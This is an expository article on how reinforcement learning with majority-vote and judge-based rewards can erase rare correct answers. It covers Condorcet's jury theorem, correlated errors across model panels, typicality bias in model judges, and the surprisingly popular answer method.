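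Researchers look for lost correct answers with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time before training, and that after training it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of success in one attempt | 16% | 47.5% |
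| Average chance of at least one success in 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

Someone who looked only at single attempts would see a large improvement and miss the lost solution.

A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real models, as Yang (2026) recounts in *What Outcome RL Buys*. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had hundreds of attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

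Rare solutions are hard to reinforce because the model has to produce one before it can be rewarded for it. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and makes eight attempts in a training step, the chance that any of them is correct is less than 8%. In Yang's small training run, rewards improved a model's success on a problem only after the model had produced a correct solution to it.

Chance is only one reason fine-tuned models can lose rare correct answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a toy problem with many correct answers, some common and some rare. The researchers calculated the average reward exactly, so training couldn't miss a rare success by chance. Even so, the existing penalties they tested either left the model less accurate or moved it further from its original mix of correct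 answers. The paper's own penalty, CoKL, kept more of the correct answers in use at similar accuracy.

Yang compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, giving each eight attempts at physics and math problems. Training mostly helped the models finish within the length limit and give the right answer more consistently. The gain from problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the loss from problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight, was never more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. When Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, only about five of these successes held up.

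So training added few new solutions, but the small net figure is no evidence that it removed many. Eight attempts are too few to be sure, though, because they would usually miss a solution that the starting model finds once in 100 attempts.

*AuXSpec* (2026) allowed more attempts and found a clear gain. It used reinforcement learning to train a model to turn descriptions of programs into formal specifications that a computer can check. With 256 attempts at each of about 300 problems, the trained model solved 96.3% and the starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. It also solved more problems in eight attempts than the starting model did in 256. The starting model might have found some of the missing solutions in thousands of attempts, but in practice training made rare or absent solutions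 available.

According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), it "remains debated" whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities. Results so far suggest that training can make a model lose rare solutions but doesn't have to. *AuXSpec* cites earlier work in which long training added the most solutions where the starting model was weak, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### A new construction that a checker accepted

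AI models can also find correct answers that are unusual by human standards. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard, so no fast method for doing it is known. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

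That is strong evidence that models can still give unfamiliar answers after training. It doesn't show how many other unusual solutions training removed, or whether training made this one more likely. The proof also has a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. Lean accepts a valid proof however strange its approach, but a rater choosing the more promising of two unfinished arguments may well favor the more familiar one.

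## Training on the model's own majority answer

A program that checks proofs or code can reward a correct answer however unusual it is. For questions with no such program and no answer key, some researchers use a majority-vote reward, which treats the model's own most frequent answer as correct. This often raises accuracy a great deal, because the most frequent answer is often right. When it is wrong, training makes the model give it more often and can make the model stop giving the correct answer at all.

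### How a vote becomes a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the test questions themselves without seeing the answers. Training repeats five steps:

1. The model answers a question 64 times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and counts the votes.
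3. The most frequent answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct.
4. Half of the responses go into training. Each earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. The training algorithm makes rewarded responses more likely and the rest less likely, and the updated model goes back to step 1.

The algorithm in step 5 compares each response with the others to the same question:

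$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 32 responses in which 18 share a wrong answer, ten are correct and four contain other mistakes. The average reward is 0.56, so the 18 wrong responses each get an advantage of about +0.9 and the other 14 get about −1.1. Training therefore discourages the ten correct responses as much as the four with other mistakes. As *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the vote discards every answer that didn't come first, whatever its quality.

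Zuo and colleagues still achieved large gains, raising the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model's average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Some of the improvement may come from finishing within the token limit. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, another competition set, a smaller model's average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072.

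The models also became more accurate than their first majority answers. On one set of problems, the smaller model's average accuracy after training was over 20 points higher than that of its majority vote before training. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the repeated voting, since an improved model produces better labels for the next round.

They also found that most rewards can be right even when most labels are wrong. At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose that 17 of 100 responses share a wrong answer, five are correct, and 78 give various other wrong answers. The shared answer becomes the label, but the 78 other wrong responses still correctly get a reward of zero, so 78% of the rewards are right. However, only the 17 responses that match the wrong label earn a positive reward, so training on this question still favors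 the wrong answer.

### Condorcet's jury theorem in both directions

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a jury's majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each of $n$ voters, an odd number, independently picks the right one with probability $p$. The majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

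If five independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is 68% (34.6% for exactly three, 25.9% for four and 7.8% for five). If each is right 40% of the time, the chance is 32% (23.0%, 7.7% and 1.0%).

| Number of votes | Majority right if each vote is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each vote is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
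| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Taking more votes identifies the answer the model gives most often more reliably, which helps only if that answer is right. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as the wrong votes are scattered.

Repeated answers from one model to one question are independent random draws, so the theorem applies to them directly. Questions on which the model favors a wrong answer correspond to Koriat's consensually wrong questions. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found one such question, problem 3 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The right answer was 4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 2 more often than 4, and accuracy fell as the number of votes rose to 30. On two other problems, more votes helped until accuracy leveled off. The decline on problem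 3 is what the theorem predicts, though Yu and colleagues ran only five trials per problem.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of a majority vote into two parts. For a question with two possible answers,

$$\text{chance that the vote is wrong} = B + (1 - 2B)\,V$$

$B$ is 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. $V$ is the chance that the most common answer in a set of samples differs from the model's most probable answer. In the five-vote example, $V$ is 32% whether each vote is right 60% or 40% of the time. At 60%, $B$ is 0 and the majority is wrong 32% of the time. At 40%, $B$ is 1 and the majority is wrong 68% of the time, because it is right only when it differs from the model's most probable answer.

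Taking more samples shrinks $V$ towards zero but leaves $B$ unchanged, so the error rate over many questions approaches the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is wrong. These questions generally can't be identified from the votes, since a decisive majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong. The researchers' training method therefore addresses only $V$, by making more cautious updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best rival method in 24 of 30 settings. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly gives positive rewards only when the majority is strong. Neither precaution would stop training from rewarding a model that says "Philadelphia" almost every time.

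### How correct minority answers disappear

Each round of training changes the next round's vote, so a wrong majority can keep growing. If each round reaches the exact best solution to the standard training objective with $\beta$ at 1, and the result becomes the reference model for the next round, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by $e$, about 2.7. In the example of 18 wrong votes and ten correct ones, the wrong answer's lead then grows from 1.8 to 1 to about 36 to 1 in three rounds. If the correct answer had started with the 18 votes, its lead would have grown just as fast.

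In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) looked for this by following individual problems through real training runs. They define the correct-answer extinction window as the brief period early in training when the correct answer can still compete, before a wrong answer shuts it out for good. They examined the MATH-500 problems on which Llama 3.2 3B ended up worse or stayed wrong. The correct answer initially won the vote on these problems about 58% of the time, but almost never did by the last third of training. Problems that had got worse rarely recovered.

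| Model, trained on MATH-500 | Problems that got worse | Problems newly learned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% | 89.1% |

Across these models and two benchmarks, 31 times as many problems got worse as were newly learned (21.6% and 0.7%). Accuracy still rose for all three models, so training didn't necessarily do more harm than good. A problem counts as learned only if the model couldn't solve it at the start, so the 0.7% excludes problems that went from half right to always right. More than half of Llama's problems got worse, so its accuracy could rise only if the gains elsewhere were large or many of the losses were small. Someone watching only overall accuracy would have missed these losses.

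Shen and colleagues examined which rewards were wrong when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500. The share of accurate rewards barely changed, from 94.7% in the first 15 updates to 94.2% in the last 15. In those last 15 updates, 82% of the errors were false positives, where a wrong response earned a reward. These made up about 4.7% of all rewards, while false negatives, where a correct response earned none, made up only about 1%.

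Once training has eliminated a correct answer, no correct responses are left to deny credit to, so a low rate of false negatives doesn't show that training preserved correct minority answers. Questions the model could never solve also produce only false positives, so we can't work out from the 82% how many correct answers training eliminated.

Comparing this method with training on the true answers gives better evidence of loss. Shen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 40 competition questions, using either the model's own majority answers or the true answers, and then had each trained version answer every question 32 times.

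| Reward used in training | Accuracy in a single attempt | Questions with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the model's majority answer | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| Match with the true answer | 88.2% | 95.0% |

The majority reward helped a lot, as the model's accuracy had started at 12.4%. But after training, the model was right almost every time on half of the questions and never right on the other half, even though it could answer most of those when trained with better rewards. This result comes from one training run, and the damage doesn't always occur. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, the share of questions with at least one correct answer was about 93% under either reward.

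### Keeping or recovering the minority

Lin and colleagues detect an open extinction window using the flip rate, the share of recent training steps in which a problem's majority answer changed. The flip rate is high while no answer dominates and falls once one does, usually before accuracy visibly drops. The correct answer made up 41.1% of Llama's responses during high-flip phases and 3.3% after the flip rate collapsed. Calculating the flip rate requires no answer key, but a falling rate shows only that one answer is coming to dominate, not whether that answer is correct.

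Their remedy, TTRL-Guard, makes three changes:

- It reduces rewards on a problem while the majority answer keeps changing.
- During that phase, it gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
- It randomly skips updates on problems where answers once competed but one now dominates.

For Llama, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2%. The two Qwen models gained two to three points. TTRL-Guard gives minority answers more time during training but does not identify which ones are correct. In the example with 32 votes, the correct answer, with ten votes, would qualify for the small reward, but so would a second wrong answer with ten, and a correct answer with five would get nothing.

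*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) uses the responses themselves to try to find the correct answer when only a minority of them reach it. The method links responses that give the same answer. A link is stronger if the two responses' reasoning shares more text and if the model was more confident in both, measured by the average log-likelihood of their words. All responses start with equal weight, and the method repeatedly increases the weight of those with strong links to other heavily weighted responses until one group of strongly linked responses remains. That group's answer becomes the label.

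Because the weights start out equal, a larger group has a head start. Ignoring confidence, a correct group of $n$ responses beats a wrong group of $m$ only if

$$c_{\text{correct}} > \frac{m-1}{n-1}\; c_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $c$ is the strength of the links within each group. Eight correct responses facing 24 wrong ones would need links about 3.3 times as strong, which is unlikely. Confidence lowers the bar if the model is surer of its correct responses. With the gap that Mehrish and Vascon measured, the requirement falls to slightly below 1, so eight correct responses could win with links no stronger than those of the 24.

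Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE improved accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for the majority vote. Its largest reported advantage over the vote was 7.5 points, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA, where training on the majority answer lowered accuracy from 23.5% to 21.2% and CoRE raised it to 28.7%. But weighting each vote by confidence, without the links, did better than CoRE there, reaching 36.2%. CoRE also did worse than the majority vote in some cases, such as Qwen3-8B on GPQA (37.4% against 42.0%).

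CoRE's measure of confidence is also a measure of typicality. It can favor an unpopular answer if the reasoning behind that answer is predictable to the model, but not if the reasoning is also unusual. Mehrish and Vascon acknowledge that the measure can fail when a model is overconfident in its mistakes.

Other methods use evidence from outside the votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers before rewarding them. Shen and colleagues train a separate model as a judge on other questions with known answers, focusing on majority answers that are wrong and minority answers that are correct. If the judge rejects the most common answer, it considers the runner-up. If it rejects both, no response earns a reward. On a fixed set of 92,160 responses, this method cut false positives by 73%, but it also increased the number of correct responses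 that went unrewarded. Accuracy after training was higher than with the plain majority vote in all nine settings they tested. In one comparison, training the judge reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 52% to 18%.

### When agreement deserves trust

Agreement is better evidence when it comes from different models. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models independently solve each problem once and took their most common answer. For 164 programming problems, Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they produced identical outputs on a shared set of inputs. All four programs agreed on 147 problems, and 95.2% of the agreed programs passed separate tests. On the other 17 problems, the most common version passed 52.9% of the time.

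These percentages correspond to 140 of 147 and nine of 17. Unanimity was therefore a very good sign, but seven of the 15 failures were unanimous, so a developer who checked only the split cases would have missed nearly half of them. Accuracy also varied by subject, with unanimous answers right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% on GPQA.

A panel of models can also improve accuracy when more samples from one model don't. On AIME 2024, the majority answer from 32 samples of one model was right on 43.3% of problems, while the four-model panel's majority answer was right on 70.0%. Stronger panel members could explain part of that gap. When Liu compared panels with repeated samples of equal average accuracy, the panels still led by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference was close to zero.

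### Why correlated errors matter

Liu attributes this to different models making different mistakes. Averaged over five benchmarks, the correlation between the errors of two samples was 0.68 when they came from the same model, 0.52 when they came from different models in the Qwen family, and 0.47 when they came from different families. A correlation of 1 would mean that both samples failed on exactly the same questions, and 0 would mean that one sample's failure on a question gave no information about whether the other would fail.

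For a given question, samples from one model are independent and have the same chance of being right, but that chance varies from question to question. The table shows three invented models that are each right 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

| How often the model is right | Correlation between errors | Accuracy of a very large vote |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time on every question | 0 | 100% |
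| 75% of the time on three-quarters of the questions, 15% on the rest | 0.28 | 75% |
| Always on 60% of the questions, never on the rest | 1 | 60% |

Voting removes the first model's mistakes because they are random, but the third model repeats its mistakes every time, so taking more votes from it doesn't help. Votes from a different model help to the extent that it fails on different questions. A correlation of 0.47 is still high, so four models provide much less evidence than four independent voters would.

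Correlated failures do the most harm when the wrong answers match. If a hard problem defeats four models and each gives a different wrong answer, the split warns the developer. If all four give the same wrong answer, nothing does. Liu calls the rate of such cases the shared-error floor. In the simplest version of Liu's formula, a panel of $M$ models has

$$\text{floor} = s^M \times P(\text{all } M \text{ are wrong})$$

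where $s$ is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the popular wrong answer. Suppose that all four models are wrong on 30% of questions. If $s$ is 0.5, they agree on the same wrong answer on about 2% of all questions. If $s$ is 0.9, as it might be for a widespread misconception like the Philadelphia one, they do so on about 20%.

Liu measured a floor of zero on AIME, 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, where wrong answers often coincide because each question has only ten options. The GPQA figure covers six questions. On two of them, the panel was right and the grading program had misread its answer. On a third, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key wanted it per gram, which reflects a shared convention more than a false belief. On a fourth, they all linked an absorption line to the hydrogen signal that astronomers most often associate with it,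 but the key gave a different answer.

Liu also tested whether other models' votes make a better training signal than a model's own. Each model produced eight solutions to each of 6,000 grade-school math problems, then trained on solutions that matched a chosen target. The table shows the change in accuracy on MATH-500, in percentage points.

| Target | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own majority answer | +1.5 | +9.0 |
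| The majority answer of three other models | +4.5 | +8.5 |
| The true answer | +5.5 | +10.5 |

Training the smaller model on the other models' votes produced most of the gain that training on the true answers did, while training it on its own votes produced little. The larger model did almost equally well with either set of votes. Liu suggests that its own majority answers were already reliable enough to learn from. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the half-point difference between the larger model's results with the two sets of votes could easily be noise.

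## How evaluations can separate typicality from truth

Developers can't correct a judge's bias towards typical answers until they have detected it. Ordinary test sets are bad at detecting it because they contain few typical falsehoods or atypical truths. Evaluators can expose the bias by choosing the answers more carefully, rewriting them, or analyzing the judge's verdicts statistically. They also need a way to establish the truth that doesn't depend on popular belief.

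### Why ordinary test sets hide the error

The test in the earlier example has 45% typical truths, 45% atypical falsehoods, and 5% each of typical falsehoods and atypical truths. The table compares how the judge that accepts anything typical does on this test with how one that usually recognizes the truth but leans towards typical answers does.

| | Accepts whatever is typical | Leans towards typical answers |
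|---|---|---|
| Typical truths accepted | 100% | 95% |
| Atypical truths accepted | 0% | 70% |
| Typical falsehoods accepted | 100% | 40% |
| Atypical falsehoods accepted | 0% | 10% |
| **Accuracy on this test** | 90% | 90% |
| **Accuracy with equal numbers of each kind** | 50% | 79% |

The two judges get the same score on the ordinary test, but a balanced test separates them by 29 percentage points.

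The four acceptance rates also show how much typicality affects the second judge. Its acceptance rate is 25 percentage points higher for typical answers than for atypical ones when both are true, and 30 points higher when both are false. Truth has a larger effect, raising acceptance by 55 points among typical answers and 60 among atypical ones.

An evaluator could estimate these rates only roughly from the ordinary test. A test of 200 answers would include only ten atypical truths, so the 70% acceptance rate would have a margin of error of about 28 points. A balanced test of the same size would include 50 of them, which would reduce the margin to about 13 points.

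### Balanced sets

To build a balanced set, an evaluator has to know how typical each answer is and whether it is true. Surveys or samples from models can show which answers are typical. The evaluator has to check whether they are true against a separate source, such as an atlas, because a majority of raters might wrongly mark Philadelphia as true.

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, use a related design for multiple-choice questions. They measure an option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views and write several versions of each question with the same right answer but different wrong ones. In one version, all three wrong options are more popular than the right answer, and in another, all three are less popular. If a model tends to pick popular options, it should do worse on the first version. The table shows accuracy on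 874 questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | Wrong options more popular | Wrong options less popular |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Popular wrong options lowered the two commercial models' accuracy by about nine points, but not the four small models'. Abdallah and colleagues conclude instead that popularity bias is widespread and weaker in the commercial models. They rely on the correlation between answering correctly and choosing a popular option, which averaged −0.86 over 22 open models when the wrong options were more popular. But in that version the right answer is always the least popular option, so even random guessing would produce a strong negative correlation. They also report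 that when models got a question wrong that they could answer unaided, they chose an option more popular than the right answer 99.8% of the time, but the design allowed hardly any other kind of error.

The small models may be biased even though their accuracy stays steady. Abdallah and colleagues point out that a world-famous wrong option may be easier to rule out because it is less relevant to the question, which could cancel out a real bias toward famous answers. It is hard to change an answer's popularity without changing something else about it.

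Balancing a set also makes typicality useless as evidence of truth. In the ordinary test above, typical answers are true nine times out of ten, but in the balanced one they are true half the time. A judge that doesn't know this may reasonably keep trusting typical answers when it is unsure. To avoid counting that sensible guess as bias, the evaluator should tell the judge how the set was built or give it enough material to check each answer. Balanced accuracy also doesn't predict accuracy in ordinary use. To estimate that accuracy, the evaluator has to weight the four rates by how often each kind of answer comes up.

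### Changing only the wording or only the claim

Paired answers can show whether a judge responds to typical wording or typical content. To test wording, an evaluator states the same claim in two ways, such as "Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania" and "Pennsylvania has its seat of government at Harrisburg". To test content, the evaluator uses the same sentence structure for different claims, such as "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania" and "Erie is the capital of Pennsylvania". Both are false and they differ only in the city, so a judge that accepts the first more often is responding to the city.

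Evaluators usually have a language model do the rewriting, which can introduce other differences. If the model also tidies up the grammar, a judge may prefer the new version for that reason. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) deal with this by rewriting each answer twice. The model first adds a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrites the result to remove it. The judge compares only these two versions, which should carry similar traces of rewriting.

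If odd wording makes a claim less clear, a judge is right to mark it down. Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people compare the two versions in each of 100 pairs per feature, and used the majority preference as a standard for the models. That standard would be unreliable for typicality, because people may share the models' bias. Raters would be better used to check that the two versions make the same claim equally clearly.

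An evaluation can also keep the answer fixed and change only what the judge is told about it. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added notes to identical answers, such as one saying that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful or that 87% found it unhelpful, so any change in score must come from the note. Across seven kinds of cue, some of which required rewriting the answer, unfavorable cues lowered scores more than favorable ones raised them. Adding a note isolates the effect of claims about popularity, but can't test whether a judge favors an answer because it sounds ordinary.

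### Regression on truth and likelihood

With enough verdicts on existing answers, an evaluator can estimate the effects of truth and typicality together instead of building matched pairs. A simple version is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{reject})} = a + b \times \text{truth} + c \times \ell$$

where truth is 1 or 0 and $\ell$ is the answer's average log-likelihood per token, in standard deviations. If $c$ is 0.5, an answer that is one standard deviation more predictable has about 1.65 times the odds of acceptance of another answer that is equally true. Further terms can control for length, clarity and subject.

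The log-likelihoods should come from a model unrelated to the judge, because the judge's own log-likelihoods would partly reflect the facts it learned in training and how much the text resembles its own output. Using a model from another developer reduces both problems but doesn't remove them, since language models are trained on much of the same text.

This method needs more answers when truth and typicality are strongly correlated. In the ordinary test described earlier, their correlation is 0.8, so separating their effects with ordinary linear regression would take about $1/(1-0.8^2)$, or 2.8, times as many answers as in a balanced set.

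As in the HelpSteer test, the estimate of $c$ can be too low if the truth labels come from raters who share the bias, and too high if predictable answers are better in ways the regression doesn't measure.

Adding a direct measure of popularity would help separate it from wording and content. Abdallah and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.70 between page views and the models' own measures of familiarity, so the two overlap but aren't interchangeable.

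### Reference answers, tests and proof checkers

All of these designs need a source of truth, and polling more models won't provide one if the models share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

A reference answer lets an evaluator check the judge's verdict against something researched in advance, though the reference can be wrong if its source is. Comparing answers with the reference can also introduce errors. An exact text match would reject "the city of Harrisburg" if the reference answer is "Harrisburg", while a model asked whether two answers mean the same thing may accept a wrong answer because it is familiar.

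An evaluator of code can run each program on test inputs and compare the results with the judge's verdicts. An unusual program passes if its outputs are right, but a wrong one may also pass if the tests omit the cases where it fails. Proof checkers such as Lean leave less room for error, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. A reader could easily overlook a difference if the formal version looks like a familiar theorem.

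### Having the judge answer first

A judge may accept "Philadelphia" as the capital of Pennsylvania because it doesn't know the capital or because the familiar name outweighs what it knows. An evaluator can tell these causes apart by asking the judge the question before showing it any answers. If the judge answers "Harrisburg" and later accepts "Philadelphia", ignorance is unlikely to explain the error.

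Abdallah and colleagues tried this with five models. Without options, the models answered 34.9% of the questions correctly. When those correctly answered questions were shown again with three wrong options more popular than the right answer, the models chose the right answer 52.0% of the time. They often failed to use what they apparently knew, but the published results don't include their accuracy on the same questions with less popular wrong options, so we can't tell how much popularity contributed.

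They also report that 29% of the errors made with popular wrong options were on questions that the same model got right with unpopular ones, and take this as evidence of bias. But the four small models in the table above were at least as accurate with the popular options, so they must have made at least as many errors with unpopular options on questions they got right with popular ones.

Having judges answer the question themselves before grading can also be used as a correction, and it helped in earlier experiments with misleading explanations. But judges may commit to their own answer, which is often the common one. A judge that has just named Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania has a new reason to reject the correct answer, Harrisburg. Judges also aren't good at choosing among their own solutions. In Liu's tests, a model that scored its own candidate solutions achieved almost none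 of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought.

### The surprisingly popular answer

When there is no reference answer, people's predictions of each other's answers sometimes reveal that the majority is wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give it. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it isn't the most popular.

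In the Philadelphia experiment, people who voted yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who voted no expected to be in the minority, so both groups predicted a high yes vote. The actual yes vote was lower than predicted, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

Prelec and colleagues show why this should work with an idealized model in which everyone reasons perfectly from limited evidence:

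1. Before thinking about what they personally know, people consider it slightly more likely than not, by odds of 7 to 5, that Philadelphia is the capital.
2. They know that 20 in 21 people would vote yes if it were the capital, and two in three if it weren't. They don't know which is the case.
3. Each person's own knowledge then points towards yes or no, and they vote accordingly. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, two-thirds vote yes.
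4. By Bayes' theorem, a yes voter is now 2/3 sure of being right and a no voter is 5/6 sure.

A yes voter predicts the yes vote by averaging the two possibilities, weighted by how likely each seems:

$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{20}{21} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{6}{7} \approx 86\%$$

The same calculation for a no voter gives 5/7, or about 71%. With twice as many yes voters as no voters, the average prediction is 81%. Only 67% actually vote yes, so the method chooses no.

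For the question about Columbia, Prelec and colleagues have people start from different odds, 2 to 1 against Columbia being the capital. Two-thirds of people would vote yes if it were the capital, but only one-sixth would if it weren't.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes vote | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes vote predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
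| Yes vote predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence ratings but opposite correct answers, so no method that uses only votes and confidence could get both right. The predictions add the missing information, which is how many yes votes people would expect if the answer were different.

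The predicted vote generally falls between the vote people would expect if the answer were true and the vote they would expect if it were false. As long as an answer attracts more votes when it is true, a true answer will get more votes than predicted and a false one fewer.

### How well it works with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items and found that it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, partly because people predicted a nearly even split on most of the general knowledge questions. That left little room for an answer to be surprisingly popular.

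On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than a method that chose the answer whose supporters were most confident, but that difference could be due to chance.

The tests on art prices show how the method can recover an unusual answer. Art professionals and members of the public chose a price range for each work. Expensive works are rare, so it is reasonable to doubt that any particular work is expensive. But if each person allows for this rarity separately, the vote counts it many times. For a work worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, while a majority vote of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

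The method fails if the available evidence points everyone to the wrong answer. If nobody in the group has heard of Harrisburg, their predictions can't reveal that it is the capital. People can also manipulate the result by predicting fewer votes than they expect for the answer they want to win. If some find predicting too hard and say 50%, the result moves closer to the majority answer, though this shouldn't make it worse than an ordinary vote.

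Small groups add random error. In simulations with 50 questions and 30 people, the method's advantage over majority voting was statistically significant only 40% of the time. Developers who collect ratings from just a few people per answer would have even less data.

### Trying it with language models

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on five open models, asking each for yes-or-no answers and for predictions of how other language models would answer. On 100 factual questions, with 25 samples from one model at a time, the method's accuracy stayed within about two points of majority voting. No method of combining answers helped consistently across the paper's benchmarks.

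This is unsurprising when all the answers come from one model. The method needs some respondents who know more than others, and here the same model produces both the "Harrisburg" and the "Philadelphia" answers. Groups of different models could include an informed minority, but the method gave no consistent improvement there either.

Choosing the surprisingly popular answer did especially badly on 35 expert-level questions, where the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the signal can point away from the truth. The result needs repeating, because there were so few questions and the paper's appendix instead describes large gains on this benchmark. The method's chance-level performance on their forecasting questions is weaker evidence against it, because the models had no way of knowing the outcomes.

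The models predicted one another's answers better than they judged whether an answer was correct. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using those predictions as a warning, so that a system looks up the answer or defers to someone else when the risk of a shared mistake seems high.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, report a more negative result for the surprisingly popular method. Instead of asking models to predict each other's answers, they estimate these predictions from how often the models agree across many questions. In a simulation with two options and four models, which were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the method was 79.9% accurate and majority voting was 85.1% accurate.

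But the simulated models make independent mistakes, and each is right more often than not. No question systematically misleads them, so there is no shared error for the method to correct. The simulation shows that the method lowers accuracy on ordinary questions, but it doesn't show that the method would fail on questions like the one about Pennsylvania.

Ai and colleagues do better by giving more accurate models more weight, so that a more accurate minority can outvote the majority. When there are two options and the models' errors are independent, the best weight for a model with accuracy $x$ is $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first can outvote five of the second.

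Without an answer key, however, the weights depend on how much the models agree, so a model that often gives correct but unusual answers may look inaccurate. On a set of multiple-choice questions where at least two of four strong models chose the same wrong option, weighting raised accuracy only from 17.2% to 24.8%.

### Correcting judges and reward models

Researchers can use paired answers for training as well as testing. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features that reward models and model judges may overvalue: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On their test pairs, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

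The preference data seems to be part of the cause. In a sample of the data used to train the four reward models, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. A reward model could learn from these choices that lists and jargon are good in themselves.

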